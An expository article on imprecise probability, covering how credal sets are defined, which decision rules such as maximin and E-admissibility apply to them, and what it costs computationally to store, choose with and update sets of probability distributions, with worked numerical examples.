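# The Computational Cost of Reasoning and Learning with Sets of Probabilities

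## Sets of probabilities and what an agent must compute with them

Imprecise probability is the branch of probability theory that represents an agent's uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A Bayesian agent who is unsure whether it will rain tomorrow has to choose one probability, such as 0.4. An agent with imprecise probabilities can keep every distribution that puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6, and judge an action by its lowest and highest expected values across them. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers work with such sets, and since about 2020 a research programme called infra-Bayesianism has tried to build a theory of learning agents on a generalised version of them.

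A single distribution over n outcomes is a list of n numbers, but a set of distributions typically has infinitely many members. It takes computation to represent the set, revise it when evidence arrives, and search it for the worst case every time the agent acts. The agent can store a finite list of distributions and use their mixtures to represent the rest, though for some sets this is only an approximation. Whether this makes the agent practical depends heavily on the task.

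### Why hold more than one distribution

The simplest reason to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one is scarce data. *Imprecise probability foundations*, a set of lecture slides by Quaeghebeur (2026), compares a coin flipped twice with a coin flipped two million times, where both came up heads half the time. The standard estimate of the chance of heads is one half for both coins, which does not show that the first estimate rests on far less data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the limiting case, comparing a coin known to be fair with a coin of wholly unknown bias. With sets, the fair coin gets the single value 0.5 and the unknown coin gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

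Defenders of single distributions correctly reply that the difference shows up in how the agent would learn: after a hundred tosses one more hardly matters, while the first toss of an unknown coin changes belief a lot. But this does not explain why anyone would rather bet on the fair coin. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example makes the difficulty precise with an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite, so no single distribution fits both. An agent who compares worst cases can hold both preferences, because red wins with probability 1/3 against a worst case of 0 for blue, and "blue or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 against a worst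 case of 1/3 for "red or yellow". Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead explain the choices as a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers you a bet may well have an advantage.

Sometimes data exist but are incomplete. In another of Quaeghebeur's examples, a cheap blood test on eight people finds one with group AB and two with group O, but reports only "A or B" for the other five. The share of group A could be anything from 0 to 5/8. A treatment with effectiveness 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 on groups A, B, AB and O therefore has an expected effectiveness between 0.425 and 0.4875. A rival treatment, with effectiveness 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, has the same interval, but the first treatment is better if all five people are B, and the second is better if all five are A. Using a single distribution would require a guess about how the five divide, and would hide the fact that the choice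 of treatment depends on it.

Missing information about dependence has the same effect. If two events have probabilities p and q, and nobody knows how they are related, the probability that both happen can lie anywhere from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q). If both events have probability 0.7, the range is 0.4 to 0.7. Assuming independence gives 0.49, but there is no evidence for that assumption.

A deeper problem for a learning agent is that the truth may not be among its models. A Bayesian learner spreads its prior belief over a class of hypotheses, and the classical guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true environment belongs to the class. Suppose a learner believes that a series of flips comes from one coin with a fixed unknown bias, and predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2), which is Laplace's rule. The flips it sees are one head, then two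 tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. After the first few runs, the learner ends each run by assigning a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, but every flip in the next run lands on the other side. Its estimated probability of heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds forever, while its belief about the bias grows narrower as the flips accumulate.

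Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call Bayesian agents in this position "confidently wrong". They argue that the position is normal, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no class of hypotheses small enough to compute with can include a complete description of it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a more specific example from game theory. Alice and Bob play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy is in some class H. But a strategy that does well against everything in H may be outside H, so if both learn well, at least one may face an opponent whose strategy is not in H. Finding a general and natural class without this defect is called the "grain of truth" problem, and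 it is still open.

The usual fallback is agnostic learning, which makes no assumptions about the environment and requires only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak note that this is often computationally intractable even for learners that only predict labels, and that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting for rewards, the amount of data needed is usually prohibitive too. Sets of distributions offer a middle option, in which a hypothesis is a partial specification that fixes some features of the environment and admits every distribution that has them. One such hypothesis is that, after the first hundred flips, heads always make up between 30 and 70 per cent of the flips so far. It is true of the doubling runs, and an agent can hold it without knowing the pattern. However, the agent can then aim only for what the true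 hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, which is weaker than what a full description would have allowed.

In the philosophical debate, Schoenfield has argued that evidence always supports a precise degree of belief, and that real agents may be imprecise only because their computing capacity is limited. This is a surprising reason to use sets of probabilities if working with them takes more computation than working with single distributions.

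### Definitions and a three-outcome example

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the modern theory from the 1970s on and coined the term "credal set". In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived choice by worst-case expected utility from axioms about preferences. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave a general theory and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, did much to make "imprecise probability" the common term.

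A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions over the possible outcomes. Closed means that the set includes the limits of its own members, so that with finitely many outcomes there is always an actual worst case. Convex means that if p and q belong to the set, so does every mixture of them, λp + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1. (Usage varies, and Quaeghebeur asks only that the set be nonempty.)

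Levi argued for convexity on the grounds that an agent torn between p and q should not rule out any compromise between them. This argument is weaker when there are several variables, because a mixture of p and q can lose an independence that holds under both. Suppose two events are independent under p, with probability 1/3 each, and also under q, with probability 2/3 each. The half-and-half mixture gives each event probability 1/2 but gives the pair probability 5/18 instead of 1/4, so the events are not independent under the mixture.

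Suppose f assigns a number to each outcome, as the payoff of a bet does. The lower expectation of f is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the credal set, and its upper expectation is the largest. An extreme point is a member of the set that is not a mixture of other members. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so with finitely many outcomes its minimum and maximum over the set occur at extreme points. A credal set is finitely generated if it consists of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. With finitely many outcomes, such a set is a polytope whose corners are its extreme points. A set shaped like a disc is not finitely generated, because every point on its rim is extreme.

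A small example will serve throughout. There are three outcomes, a, b and c, and the agent knows only that

- a has a probability in [0.2, 0.5],
- b has a probability in [0.3, 0.6],
- c has a probability in [0.1, 0.4].

The distributions over three outcomes can be drawn as the points of an equilateral triangle of height 1. Each corner stands for certainty of one outcome, and the probability of an outcome is the distance from the side opposite its corner. Each of the six bounds cuts the triangle along a line parallel to one of its sides, leaving a hexagon. The table lists the hexagon's six corners, which are the extreme points of the credal set, in order around the edge. Its last column gives the expected value of a bet f that pays 10 on a, nothing on b and 5 on c.

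| Probabilities of (a, b, c) | Bounds that meet there | Expected value of f |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | a lowest, b highest | 3.0 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | a lowest, c highest | 4.0 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | b lowest, c highest | 5.0 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | a highest, b lowest | 6.0 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | a highest, c lowest | 5.5 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | b highest, c lowest | 3.5 |

The lower expectation of f is therefore 3 and the upper expectation is 6. Setting a and c both to their lowest probabilities would give 2.5, and setting both to their highest would give 7, but neither combination is possible. The lowest probabilities, for example, are 0.2 for a and 0.1 for c, which would leave 0.7 for b, more than its upper bound allows. The interval from 3 to 6 is the natural extension of the six bounds to f, meaning the tightest bounds on the expectation of f that follow from them. The agent can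 find it without listing the corners by solving a linear program, that is, by minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities.

Each of the six bounds also excludes some distributions that the other five allow. The lower bounds on b and c leave at most 0.6 for a, so the upper bound of 0.5 on a excludes distributions in which a has a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. If that upper bound had been 0.7, the agent could have lowered it to 0.6 without losing any distributions.

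### Choosing an action

With one distribution, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value. With a credal set, the ranking of actions can differ between its distributions, and there are several reasonable ways to choose. Troffaes (2018) shows how they differ in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, using an example with six possible actions and a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

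| Action | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lower to upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

The maximin rule chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. Here that is action 5, the sure payoff.

Maximality rejects an action if some other action has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Action 5 eliminates action 4 in this way, and action 1 eliminates action 6. The intervals for 1 and 6 overlap almost entirely, but action 1 has the higher expected value at each probability of heads, so the test depends on the lower expectation of the difference between the two. Actions 1, 2, 3 and 5 survive.

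E-admissibility keeps an action if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Actions 1, 2 and 3 meet this condition. Action 5 is excluded because, for every probability of heads, at least one of those three is worth 2.4 or more.

So maximin can choose an action that is not best under any distribution. Whether that is a defect depends partly on whether the agent can randomise. If it plays action 2 with probability 1/5 and action 3 with probability 4/5, its expected payoff is 2.4 whatever the probability of heads, and it no longer has a reason to choose action 5. When such mixed actions are available, maximality and E-admissibility agree in general.

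The rules also differ in whether an agent can check only a finite list of probabilities. Maximin and maximality depend only on lower expectations, so checking the extreme points is enough. E-admissibility also requires checking their mixtures. For example, action 3 is best only when the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 2/3, so an agent that checked only the endpoints, 0.28 and 0.70, would wrongly reject it.

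Infra-Bayesian work uses maximin, which is appealing because it guarantees the agent a minimum expected reward as long as the truth is in the set. However, as Troffaes notes, maximin usually selects a single action even under complete ignorance, where the other two rules would leave the choice open. It can also go wrong over a sequence of choices. In a version of an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and is offered two bets in turn. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet on its own has a lower expectation of −10, so a maximin agent that considers them one at a time refuses both, although accepting both wins 5 for certain. An agent that compares whole plans avoids this mistake, since "accept both" has a lower expectation of 5, but the number of plans doubles with each offer, from four for two offers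 to more than a million for twenty.

### Five tasks and how to measure their cost

An imprecise-probability agent has five tasks whose computational difficulty is in question. It must store its credal set. It must update the set on evidence, usually by conditioning every member. It must infer bounds on the quantities it cares about from bounds on others, often in a credal network, which links many variables through local credal sets. It must plan its actions with the worst case in mind. And if it isn't given the right set, it must learn one by acting and observing the results. These tasks are easy with the hexagon, which has only six corners to check, but thirty yes-or-no variables already have more than a billion joint outcomes.

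Computer scientists measure computational work by how it grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of that length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

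Two harder classes arise in problems about networks. PP contains the yes-or-no problems of deciding whether more than half of a possibly exponential number of candidates pass a polynomial-time check, so it involves counting the candidates that pass, while NP involves finding one. NP with a PP oracle contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer could check in polynomial time if it got the answer to any PP question in a single step. Bounding a probability in a credal network is roughly this kind of problem, because it involves guessing the worst distribution and then adding up a huge number of terms to compute the probability under it.

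When exact answers are intractable to compute, an approximation scheme may still help. This algorithm takes any error tolerance ε > 0 and returns an answer within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one, in time polynomial for each fixed ε.

All of these measures depend on how the agent writes down its input. Describing the hexagon takes six numbers as a list of bounds and eighteen as a list of corners. This difference hardly matters with three outcomes but can become enormous with thirty.

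## Storing a credal set and choosing actions with it

A finitely generated credal set can be described by a finite list of its corners or by a finite list of linear constraints that bound probabilities or expected values. By the Minkowski–Weyl theorem, every polytope has both descriptions. Quaeghebeur (2010), in *Characterizing the set of coherent lower previsions*, converted one into the other with the free software packages cdd and lrs.

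How an agent computes a lower expectation depends on whether it stores corners or constraints. Given k corners over n outcomes, it computes the expected value at each corner and keeps the smallest, which takes about kn multiplications. Scanning the hexagon's six corners this way gave the bounds of 3 and 6 on the example bet, which pays 10 on a, nothing on b and 5 on c. Given constraints, the agent solves a linear program instead. For the example bet, it minimises 10p(a) + 5p(c), subject to the six bounds and to the probabilities of a, b and c adding up to 1. Linear programming algorithms can do this in time polynomial in the length of the constraint list, without needing the corners.

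Troffaes also gives the dual of this program, which finds the best provable guarantee instead of the worst distribution. It combines a constant with nonnegative multiples of the quantities that have stated bounds, so that the total never exceeds the bet. In the example, the bet pays 5, plus 5 if a occurs, minus 5 if b occurs. Since a has probability at least 0.2 and b at most 0.6, the bet is worth at least 5 + 1 − 3 = 3. Using the opposite bounds, 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b, it is worth at most 5 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 6. Such a proof never needs more than n − 1 of the stated bounds, however many corners the set has.

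### How long the lists can get

A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2^n corners, and a credal set can have this shape. Suppose there are 31 outcomes, where each of the first thirty has a probability between 0.01 and 0.02 and the last has the remaining probability. Sixty bounds describe this set, but it has 2^30 corners, more than a billion, because each of the thirty probabilities can be at its lowest or highest value independently of the others.

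A short list of distributions can also require a huge number of constraints. Suppose an agent starts from a distribution that gives every one of the 31 outcomes some probability, and shifts a small fixed amount between the last outcome and one of the others, in either direction. This produces sixty distributions. The agent can compute any lower expectation quickly from that list, but describing the set of their mixtures by constraints on the 31 probabilities would take 2^30 inequalities, which is impractical.

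Wallner proved that if all the constraints are bounds on the probabilities of events, the maximum number of corners for n outcomes is n!, the number of ways to order the outcomes. The hexagon reaches this maximum, with 3! = 6 corners. Ten outcomes have 1,022 events worth bounding (all except the impossible and the certain one), and the bounds can produce 3,628,800 corners.

Bounds on single outcomes produce fewer corners. According to *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (Škulj, 2022), they produce at most 1,260 corners with ten outcomes, a maximum reached when every probability lies between 1/11 and 1/9. Lowering all the lower bounds to 1/20 enlarges the set but leaves only 90 corners, so the number of corners doesn't measure how uncertain the agent is. The maximum number of corners still grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. In an example from *Information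 Fusion on Belief Networks*, 20 outcomes each have a probability of at most 0.1. Every corner gives 0.1 to ten of the outcomes and zero to the rest, so there are 184,756 corners.

The number of bounds on the expected values of arbitrary quantities has no such limit. Even with three outcomes, a credal set can be a polygon with a thousand sides. Škulj (2018), in *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions*, points out that no reasonably sized collection of values represents every such set, and that it is often more convenient to store the lower expectations of a moderate number of quantities and accept some error.

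An agent that does want all the corners can use either of two standard methods, which *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (2026) names as the state of the art. The double description method adds the constraints one at a time and updates the list of corners after each. Reverse search moves along the edges from corner to corner, using a rule that makes it unnecessary to store the corners it has visited. According to *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024), reverse search takes about vfd steps for a polytope with v corners and f faces in d dimensions, provided that no more than d faces meet at any corner. For the 31-outcome cube, that is about two trillion steps.

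When extra faces meet at a corner, reverse search can reach that corner many times under different descriptions, and the guarantee fails. It isn't known in general whether another algorithm could always list the corners in time polynomial in the combined length of the input and output. The problem is NP-hard for unbounded polyhedra, but *On Certain Polytopes Associated to Products of Algebraic Integer Conjugates* (2024) notes that the proof does not carry over to bounded ones, for which the question was still open. Credal sets are always bounded. For bounded sets, going from corners to constraints is an equivalent problem, according to *An Explicit Formula for Vertex Enumeration in the CUT(n) Polytope* (2025).

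### Families with faster formulas

For some kinds of credal set, the agent needs neither the corners nor a linear program.

**Probability intervals** bound each outcome separately, as in the hexagon, and take 2n numbers to store. To find the worst distribution for a bet, the agent first gives every outcome its lowest probability. It then distributes the remaining probability in order from the worst payoff to the best, raising each outcome to its highest probability before moving to the next. In the hexagon, the lowest probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves 0.4. Outcome b has the worst payoff and can be raised by 0.3. The last 0.1 goes to c, and a stays at 0.2. The result is the corner (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), with expected value 3. Sorting the payoffs is the slowest step, so the method is fast even with a million outcomes.

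Intervals cannot express knowledge about groups of outcomes. Suppose there are four outcomes, a to d, and the agent knows only that "a or b" has probability 1/2. The tightest intervals put each outcome between 0 and 1/2. But these intervals also allow a and b to have probability 1/2 each, which makes "a or b" certain.

**2-monotone lower probabilities** assign each event A a lower bound L(A) on its probability, such that L(A or B) + L(A and B) is at least L(A) + L(B) for any two events A and B. The lower expectation is then a Choquet integral, which takes the payoffs in increasing order, multiplies each rise by the lower probability of getting at least the higher payoff, and adds the results. In the example, the payoff rises from 0 to 5 on the event "a or c", which has lower probability 0.4, and from 5 to 10 on a, which has lower probability 0.2. The lower expectation is therefore 5 × 0.4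 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.

The formula works because the events in the sum are nested, each inside the one before. Škulj explains that for a 2-monotone L, one distribution in the set always reaches the lower bounds of all the events in such a chain at once. Each ordering of the outcomes gives one chain, and every corner comes from a chain, so the set has at most n! corners. Probability intervals are a special case, provided the agent has first tightened any bounds that no distribution in the set can reach.

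Two fair coins whose relation is unknown fall outside the family. Each comes up heads with probability 1/2, but they might always match or always differ. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2 (if they always match) and that of two heads is 0 (if they always differ). These sum to 1/2, less than the 1 obtained by adding the two coins' separate probabilities of heads. The Choquet integral therefore wrongly gives 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 for a bet that pays 1 for each head, although the expected number of heads is 1 under every distribution in the set. Storage is also a problem, because the agent may need a separate number for nearly all of the 2^n events, even though each bet uses at most n − 1 of them.

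No set of bounds on the probabilities of events, 2-monotone or not, can express a comparison such as "a is at least as probable as b". With three outcomes a, b and c, the only event bounds this comparison implies are that b has probability at most 1/2 and, equivalently, that "a or c" has probability at least 1/2. The distribution that gives a probability 0 and b and c probability 1/2 each satisfies both bounds but violates the comparison.

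**Belief functions** spread a total mass of 1 over events instead of single outcomes. Schollmeyer (2015), in *On the Number and Characterization of the Extreme Points of the Core*, describes the corresponding credal set as all the distributions produced by moving each event's mass onto outcomes inside it. In the worst case, each event's mass goes to the outcome with the lowest payoff, so the lower expectation is found by multiplying each event's mass by its lowest payoff and adding the results. The blood-test example has this form, with mass 5/8 on "A or B", 1/8 on AB and 2/8 on O. For the treatment with effectiveness 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, the lower expectation is 5/8 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.7 + 2/8 × 0.1 = 0.425, as before.

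This takes very little computation if only a few events carry mass, even when there are many corners. Schollmeyer shows that when the events are nested, the number of corners is the number of outcomes in the smallest event, multiplied for each larger event by one more than the number of outcomes it adds. Ten nested events that start with one outcome and grow by one at a time have 512 corners.

Belief functions cannot express even some simple probability intervals. Suppose each of three outcomes has a probability of at most 1/2. Then each pair of outcomes has a lower probability of 1/2 and each single outcome has a lower probability of 0, so a belief function would have to assign a mass of 1/2 to each pair. The three masses would total 3/2, but masses must sum to 1.

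**Contamination** starts from one distribution p and allows a fraction ε of the probability to be distributed in any way. The lower expectation of a bet is (1 − ε) times its expected value under p, plus ε times its lowest payoff. Dropping the three upper bounds of the hexagon leaves a set of this kind, with p = (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and ε = 0.4. The example bet is worth 25/6 under p, so its lower expectation is 0.6 × 25/6 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.5. Restoring the upper bounds raises it to 3.

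A contaminated distribution takes only n + 1 numbers to store and has at most n corners. But the gap between the upper and lower probability is ε for every event except the impossible and the certain ones, so the agent cannot be more sure of the chance of rain than of the chance of an earthquake.

### The cost of choosing

Suppose the agent has m actions to choose from and a credal set with either k corners or r constraints. The table shows how much computation each decision rule requires. Randomised maximin means choosing the mixture of actions with the highest lower expectation.

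| Rule | From k corners | From r constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | mk expected values | m linear programs |
| Maximality | the same mk values, then up to m² − m comparisons of actions | up to m² − m linear programs |
| E-admissibility | m linear programs over k mixing weights | m linear programs with about r + m constraints |
| Randomised maximin | one linear program with about k constraints | one linear program with about n constraints |

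Maximality takes more computation than maximin because it depends on the difference between each pair of actions. With a hundred actions, there are 9,900 ordered pairs to consider, whereas maximin needs only a hundred lower expectations. Troffaes suggests a faster first pass called interval dominance, which drops any action whose upper expectation is below another action's lower expectation. This takes only 2m linear programs for m actions. In the earlier coin example with six actions, it removes action 4, whose upper expectation of 2.30 is below action 5's certain payoff of 2.35.

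Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, tested whether a first pass that removes dominated actions saves time. They compared three algorithms for maximality on random decision problems with preset proportions of surviving actions. The first pass helped only one of the three, and the fastest overall was their own algorithm without it. That algorithm saves time by starting the linear programs from a common point and stopping each one early, which is possible because checking maximality requires only the sign of a lower expectation. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) extends the approach to maximin.

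An action is E-admissible if, under at least one distribution in the credal set, its expected utility is at least as high as that of every alternative. The agent can check this with a linear program, because each comparison between two actions is a linear constraint on the probabilities. If the set is stored as a list of corners, the unknowns are the weights of a mixture of those corners. In the coin example, equal weights on the two corners give heads a probability of 0.49, which is inside the range where action 3 is best, so action 3 is E-admissible.

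Whether E-admissibility or maximality takes more computation depends on how the agent stores its set. With general constraints, both need linear programs, and E-admissibility needs fewer, as the table shows. With a belief function, each comparison that maximality requires is a short sum, while E-admissibility still needs a linear program for each action. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) therefore describes E-admissibility as much more computationally demanding than maximality.

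Randomising adds little computation to maximin. The agent solves a linear program whose unknowns are the probability of playing each action and a guaranteed value t. It maximises t subject to the mixture being worth at least t at every corner. In the coin example, the solution is the mixture of actions 2 and 3 described earlier, which guarantees 2.40. If the agent has constraints instead of corners, it can replace the requirement at every corner with the dual proof described above, and solve for the mixture and the proof together. Finding all the optimal mixtures under E-admissibility is harder with at least one known algorithm, which Troffaes reports may have to consider m! linear programs.

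So for all of these rules, an agent can work directly from constraints without listing the corners. That changes when the payoffs are also uncertain. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2022) studies agents who only partly know how much they value each consequence. Expected value is then not linear, because it is a sum of unknown probabilities multiplied by unknown values. The paper's method fixes the probabilities at one corner and solves a linear program for the least favourable values, then repeats this for every corner, so its running time grows with k.

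### When outcomes are truth assignments

These costs are polynomial in the number of outcomes, but an outcome often specifies whether each of many propositions is true or false. With n propositions, there can be 2^n outcomes. A linear program with one unknown per outcome then has more than a billion unknowns for thirty propositions, even if the agent has stated only ten bounds.

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any distribution satisfies a list of stated probabilities. George Boole posed it in 1854. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who believes that a disease requires at least two of three genes, and who learns that each gene is present in 60 per cent of patients. This belief is inconsistent with the data, because it implies that patients have at least 2 of the genes on average, and the actual average is 3 × 0.6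 = 1.8. An agent that accepted bets at these probabilities would lose money whatever the truth is.

Computing a lower probability is the optimising version of the same problem. *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2010) states it as minimising the probability of one clause over distributions on all 2^n assignments. In another of Finger's examples, observers of an ant colony report that

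- at least 75 per cent of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves,
- at most a third have mandibles or cannot carry leaves,
- at most 15 per cent have mandibles.

These reports are consistent, and they imply that at least two thirds of the ants can carry leaves, because the second report implies that at least two thirds can carry leaves and have no mandibles.

If a list of r probabilities is consistent, Carathéodory's theorem guarantees a solution that gives positive probability to at most r + 1 assignments. The same limit holds for every corner of the credal set. With ten bounds on thirty propositions, each corner involves at most eleven of the billion assignments and is easy to write down, although there may be a vast number of corners. Deciding whether a list is consistent is therefore in NP, because those few assignments and their probabilities are a short proof of consistency. The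 problem is NP-hard because setting every probability to 1 turns it into ordinary satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment makes every formula in a list true. Finger notes that it stays NP-complete even for some kinds of formulas whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide.

Column generation is the usual way to solve these programs without writing them out in full. The method starts with a few assignments, some of which may break the logical rules, and penalizes any probability placed on those that do. After solving this small program, it uses the dual solution to derive the condition a new assignment must meet to reduce the penalty. It then passes this condition and the rules to an ordinary satisfiability solver. If the solver returns an assignment, that assignment becomes a new column and the process repeats. The stated probabilities are consistent if the penalty reaches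 zero, and inconsistent if it is still positive when no remaining assignment can reduce it.

In the gene example, Finger's procedure starts with probability 0.6 on having all three genes and 0.4 on having none. The doctor's hypothesis forbids having none, so the procedure tries to reduce the 0.4 to zero. Adding patients with exactly two genes lowers it to 0.1 at best, with 0.3 on each of the three pairs. No permitted assignment can reduce it further, which proves the inconsistency. Each round calls a solver for an NP-complete problem, although modern solvers are often fast. Finger gives no polynomial bound on the number of rounds, which could in principle grow as 2^r.

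The problem becomes much easier if each bound involves only a few propositions and the bounds overlap in a tree-like way. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) measures this by treewidth, a number that is small when the propositions can be covered by small groups arranged in a tree. Instead of using an unknown for the probability of each complete assignment, its algorithm uses one for each assignment within a group, and requires neighbouring groups to agree on the probabilities of the propositions they share. If thirty propositions form a chain and every bound concerns two neighbours, there are 29 groups with four assignments each, so the linear program has 116 unknowns instead of more than a billion. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for true-or-false propositions and any fixed treewidth.

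All of this relies on the constraints being linear. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) reports that satisfiability is NP-complete for a standard logic of linear inequalities between probabilities, but ∃R-complete when the constraints can also multiply probabilities. Satisfiability with products is therefore as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. Independence assumptions, which let networks describe many variables compactly, are constraints of this kind because they set the probability of two events occurring together equal to the product of their separate probabilities.

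## Updating a set of probabilities on evidence

Conditioning on evidence also makes linear problems nonlinear, because a conditional probability is a ratio. Under the generalised Bayes rule, an agent that learns event B has occurred conditions every distribution in its credal set on B. Each distribution p then gives an event A the probability p(A and B)/p(B), and the new lower expectation of a bet f is the smallest conditional expectation of f over the set.

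We can compute this minimum without handling ratios by using a bet that pays f − μ if B occurs and nothing otherwise. Under a distribution p with p(B) > 0, the bet's expected value is p(B)(E_p[f | B] − μ), so it is nonnegative exactly when the conditional expectation of f is at least μ. If every member of the set gives B a positive probability, the lower conditional expectation of f is therefore the only value of μ at which the bet has a lower expectation of zero. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) states the rule in this form.

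### Conditioning a finite list

Suppose p is a mixture of two priors, λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂. Conditioning it on B gives

p(A | B) = [λp₁(B) p₁(A | B) + (1 − λ)p₂(B) p₂(A | B)] / [λp₁(B) + (1 − λ)p₂(B)].

Conditioning a mixture of two priors gives a mixture of their posteriors, in which each prior's weight is multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that prior, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. In the hexagon example, mixing the corners (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) equally gives (0.35, 0.4, 0.25). Suppose the agent then learns "a or b". This event has probability 0.6 under the first corner and 0.9 under the second, so their weights change from 0.5 each to 0.4 and 0.6. The posterior probabilities of a are 1/3 and 5/9, so the mixture's is 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 5/9 ≈ 0.467. Conditioning the mixture directly gives the same answer, 0.35/0.75.

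The reweighting can also be undone. To get any chosen mixture of the posteriors, the agent can divide each desired weight by the probability that the corresponding prior gave to B, rescale the results to sum to 1, and use them to mix the priors before conditioning. Conditioning all the mixtures of k distributions therefore gives exactly the mixtures of their k posteriors. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for continuous parameters as well, with the likelihood of the data in place of the event B. The agent can update a finitely generated set by conditioning only the k distributions that generate it, which takes about kn operations for n outcomes and never makes the list of distributions longer.

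It often gets shorter. The table conditions the hexagon's six corners on "a or b".

| Corner (a, b, c) | Probability of "a or b" | Probability of a given "a or b" |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.333 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.556 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.333 |

The probability of a now lies between 0.25 and 0.625. The agent can delete four of the six generators, because their posteriors are mixtures of the two at the ends of this range.

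For 2-monotone lower probabilities, which include the hexagon's, the lower probability of A given B can be computed directly from the old bounds. It is L/(L + U), where L is the lower probability of "A and B" and U is the upper probability of "B without A". The lower probability of a given "a or b" is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The formula works because one distribution in a 2-monotone set always reaches both bounds at once. Simply dividing the old bounds for a by those for "a or b" gives a range that is too wide, from 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, because no distribution in the set reaches either figure.

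### Conditioning a list of constraints

An agent that stores constraints has to minimise a ratio of two linear functions. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper showed in 1962 how to turn such a problem into an ordinary linear program. They divide every probability by p(B), so the new unknowns are q = p/p(B) and t = 1/p(B). The denominator becomes the constraint that the q-values inside B add up to 1. The q-values of all outcomes add up to t, and a bound such as p(a) ≥ 0.2 becomes q(a) ≥ 0.2t, which is still linear.

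In the example, the agent minimises q(a) subject to q(a) + q(b) = 1 and the six rescaled bounds. Since q(b) is at most 0.6t and q(a) is at least 0.2t, q(a) must be at least a third of q(b), so its minimum is 0.25. The solution has t = 1.25, and dividing by t recovers the corner (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The new program has only one more unknown than the program for an unconditional expectation. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) uses the same transformation to bound probabilities in networks, which is difficult because the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of variables.

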